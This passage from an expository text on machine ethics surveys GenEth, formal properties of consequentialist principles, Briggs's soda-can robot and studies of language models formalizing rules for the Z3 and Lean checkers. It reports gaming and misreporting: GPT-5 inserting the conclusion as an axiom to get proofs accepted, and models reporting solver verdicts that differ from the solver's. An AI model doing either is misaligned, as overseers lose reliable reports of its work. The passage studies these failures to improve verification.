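2. For case 1, it raises the minimum for autonomy to −1. This excludes the negative example (0, 0, −2) and keeps the positive one (0, 0, 2).
3. Case 2 adds the negative example (0, −2, 2), which the rule still covers. GenEth excludes it by raising the minimum for staying in lane to −1.
4. The rule does not cover the positive example from case 2, (0, 2, −2). GenEth therefore adds an alternative clause, which requires a difference of at least 1 for staying in lane.

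GenEth uses contradictions to find missing features. If two cases have the same numbers but ethicists judge them differently, the program prompts for a new feature or a wider range of numbers to distinguish them.

After six cases, with two further duties about speeding and imminent harm to people, the principle has five clauses. One action is preferable to another if at least one of these is true:

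- It does better at staying in lane.
- It does better at preventing a collision.
- It does better at preventing imminent harm to people.
- It does better at keeping to the speed limit, and at most one point worse at preventing harm.
- It does at most one point worse on each of four duties: staying in lane, autonomy, the speed limit and preventing harm.

This principle gives the right answer in all six training cases, but it can give the wrong answer in others. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a bale of hay, and the car would stay in the lane and hit the bale if it took over. Taking over is preferable under the first clause, and leaving the driver in control is preferable under the second. GenEth treats this result as a tie, so the principle allows the car to take over and hit the bale. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything a driving system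 has to handle and that more cases would refine the principle, but someone has to think of those cases.

Five ethicists evaluated GenEth by answering 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients about medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%, and a majority agreed with it on every question. But 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the ethicists, who also worked on the project, agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist's answers, agreement was 95 of 112, or about 85%.

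### Conditions on the verdicts

Axioms can also state general conditions that any acceptable set of verdicts should meet. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (Limarga, Song and colleagues) treats an ethical principle as a function that takes the available plans and returns the permissible ones. It tests five principles against eight properties from ethics and seven from social choice theory, which studies methods of choosing among options, such as voting rules.

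All five principles satisfy a property from social choice that requires a permissible plan to remain permissible when other plans become unavailable. Another property, *consistency preservation*, requires at least one plan to be permissible whenever any plan is available, and is unrelated to contradictions despite its name. Only utilitarianism satisfies it, because even when every available plan is terrible, at least one is no worse than the others.

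In their example, a robot is in a burning building full of employees. It can evacuate them, extinguish the fire and call the fire department, in any order. The employees will be injured unless it evacuates them first, and the building will suffer more damage unless it extinguishes the fire first. Three of the principles concern harm. *No new harm* forbids causing avoidable harm, *remove harm* requires ending existing harm where possible, and *harm avoidance* demands both. Their verdicts depend on what the designers count as harm:

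| Principle | Only injuries count | Only fire damage counts | Both count |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new harm | evacuate first | any plan | evacuate first |
| Remove harm | any plan | extinguish first | extinguish first |
| Harm avoidance | evacuate first | extinguish first | no plan |

The result in the bottom right cell violates another of the properties from social choice, the *Aizerman* condition, under which losing only impermissible options should not make anything else permissible. With a working extinguisher, nothing is permissible. If the robot's extinguisher were broken, fire damage would be unavoidable. Harm avoidance excuses any harm that occurs under every available plan, so evacuating first would become permissible.

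Tests like these can expose a badly designed principle, but they do not determine whether damage to a building should count as harm, or how much damage would justify an injury. Limarga and colleagues find it hard to compare damage and injury, and suggest ranking safety first.

### Principles joined to observed facts

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) object to learning morality from human judgments. They cite research showing that professional ethicists' intuitions are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as anyone else's. They also hold that no valid argument leads from purely factual premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. This is true in SDL, where a consistent list of facts without deontic operators never entails Op unless p is a logical truth, because a model can make the facts true in the actual world and p false in an acceptable one.

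This argument also applies to GenEth. "Five ethicists prefer that the car take over" is a factual premise. To conclude that the car ought to take over, GenEth's designers need the further premise that whatever ethicists agree on is right.

Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid system that uses principles and observations for different purposes. The principles come from ethical theory. Applying each principle to a plan yields a *test proposition*, a statement that must be true if the plan is ethical. Machine learning then helps to establish whether the statement is true.

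Suppose a self-driving car could join a main road by pulling into traffic without waiting for a gap. The utilitarian principle yields the test proposition that no other ethical option has greater expected utility than pulling out. In some countries, drivers expect this and make room, so the proposition may be true. Elsewhere, pulling out could cause a crash, so waiting has greater expected utility and the proposition is false. The car can learn local expectations by observation, and they affect the verdict only as facts about what other drivers will do.

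The hybrid would not settle the disagreement between the two hospitals, which agree on all the facts. Kim and colleagues say they do not try to defend their principles in the paper, so designers still have to choose the principles.

How a principle is worded can matter as much as the facts. In another example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while a second car follows closely behind. One of the principles forbids actions that the agent cannot rationally believe to be compatible with other people's ethical plans. Braking satisfies this principle because the driver behind might avoid a crash, however improbable that is, while not braking violates it because the pedestrian would be killed or seriously injured. Braking would still satisfy it if the car were followed by a motorcyclist who would almost certainly die, because the motorcyclist might survive. A principle that compared probabilities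 might lead to a different conclusion.

### The robot and the soda cans

Even with the right axioms, a robot has to recognize when they apply. Before it can apply a rule against harming patients, it has to determine whether a particular act counts as harm. The answer depends on how someone describes the act, as it does with the maxims in Kant's test.

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs illustrates the difficulty using the example of a robot with only one ethical rule: do not knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to your operator. A red tower belongs to someone else, and the robot correctly refuses when its operator orders it to knock that tower down. The operator then steers the robot to face the red tower and orders it to go straight, and the robot drives into the cans.

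The robot's theory forbids knocking down the tower, but it does not entail that going straight would knock it down. Programmers can add an axiom about driving into towers, but they then need others for a tower hidden behind another and a tower that topples onto its neighbor. If they add enough axioms, the robot may spend all its time working out irrelevant consequences. This is a version of the *frame problem*, the difficulty of determining which consequences of an action matter without examining all of them.

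The robot knocks over the cans under the permissive closure rule, while the restrictive rule requires it to prove before every movement that no tower will fall.

People can also give a robot false information. In Briggs's next version, the operator claims that the robot's sensor is faulty and the red tower is green. The robot believes this and knocks the tower down. An improved robot trusts its sensors, so the operator claims that the owner has given the tower away. A third robot stops believing anyone who gives an unethical order. Nobody can fool it, but it becomes useless as soon as an honest user mixes up two towers. Briggs concludes that a robot needs to infer what people believe and intend, an ability that no ethical axiom can provide.

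### Language models as translators

Language models can supply some of the missing formulas by translating plain-language descriptions into logic, and a solver can then check the result. The studies below mostly use Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a language model extract moral dilemmas from four classic works of literature. For each dilemma, the model wrote a formula for the situation and one for each of two duties. Z3 then checked whether a person could fulfil either duty but not both. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. Z3 checks only the formulas, so if the model left out a compromise that the novel allows, Z3 would confirm a dilemma that the character does not face.

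They then trained a smaller model to argue about these dilemmas, with the model judging which arguments were better. Afterwards, its verdicts in ambiguous cases were more consistent, changing 6.6% of the time when they reversed the order of the options, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy in identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

Contracts are a harder test of translation. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, gave five language models clauses from real confidentiality agreements. Each model had to translate a clause and a statement into logic, so that Z3 could check whether the clause entailed the statement, contradicted it or did neither. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced wrong results in 25.5% of cases, and the worst, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, in 63.2%. Always giving the most common answer would have been wrong in about 52%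 of cases.

Some translations contained axioms that the contract did not support, such as obligations that outlast the agreement. Others lacked an assumption that the conclusion needed. People also disagree about which assumptions are legitimate, and two trained annotators gave the same answer only 81% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also asked the models to run the solver themselves and report its verdict. The reported verdict differed from Z3's in 15.3% to 52.5% of cases, depending on the model. A robot's controller should therefore take verdicts directly from the solver.

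In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) look for errors of meaning without needing a correct translation for comparison. A language model translates a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and Z3 checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules at first, and for 79% to 95% after a model identified faulty steps and redid them.

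A rule can pass this check and still be mistranslated. Suppose the rule is "give the dose unless the patient is allergic", and the first translation drops the exception. Translating the formula back into English then gives "give the dose", which produces the same formula, and Z3 confirms that the two match. A separate text-comparison program flagged a serious change of meaning in about 16% of the rules that passed, although that program is unreliable on legal language.

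A valid proof can hide the same kind of error. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 English logic problems into the language of Lean, a proof checker, and prove them. When each model did both jobs at once, Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the outputs, and there was no sign of systematic cheating. When the experimenters locked the translation before asking for a proof, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts, most often the conclusion it was supposed to prove. Comparing the axioms before and after the proof stage reveals these additions. DeepSeek-R1 instead tended to mistranslate the premises, which such a comparison cannot detect. In one problem, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and a language model acting as judge missed the change.

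Stronger models are now available and probably make fewer mistakes, but the kinds of mistake a solver can detect remain the same. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that divides the work in a similar way. An automatic checker looks for bad syntax, mismatched names, contradictions and rules that can never apply, while a language model judges the meaning. The table applies this division to the rule "a robot may not give a patient a drug to which the patient is allergic".

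| Mistake in the translation | Result | Can automatic checks detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bad syntax | a string that is not a formula | yes |
| Mismatched names | "allergic" in the rule, "has allergy" in the facts | yes, if the vocabulary is fixed |
| Impossible condition | a ban that applies only if the patient is both allergic and not allergic | yes |
| Invented permission | "robots may give any drug a patient requests" | only if it leads to a contradiction |
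| Reversed rule | "if giving the drug is forbidden, the patient is allergic" | no |
| Added condition | a ban that covers only severe allergies | no |

Test cases can catch some errors in the axioms. If a patient is allergic to penicillin, the theory should entail that giving penicillin is forbidden. If the rule is written backwards, so that a prohibition implies an allergy, the theory does not entail this and the test fails. A rule that covers only severe allergies will fail only if someone thinks to test a mild one.

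Wang and colleagues also suggest that, when no verdict follows, the solver could find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would produce one. A lawyer could then decide whether to accept them. A robot nurse could present such assumptions to its overseers in the same way. Someone can check whether a syrup contains penicillin by reading the label, but whether a needle prick counts as harm is a moral decision that the overseers have to make, and their answer becomes part of the code.
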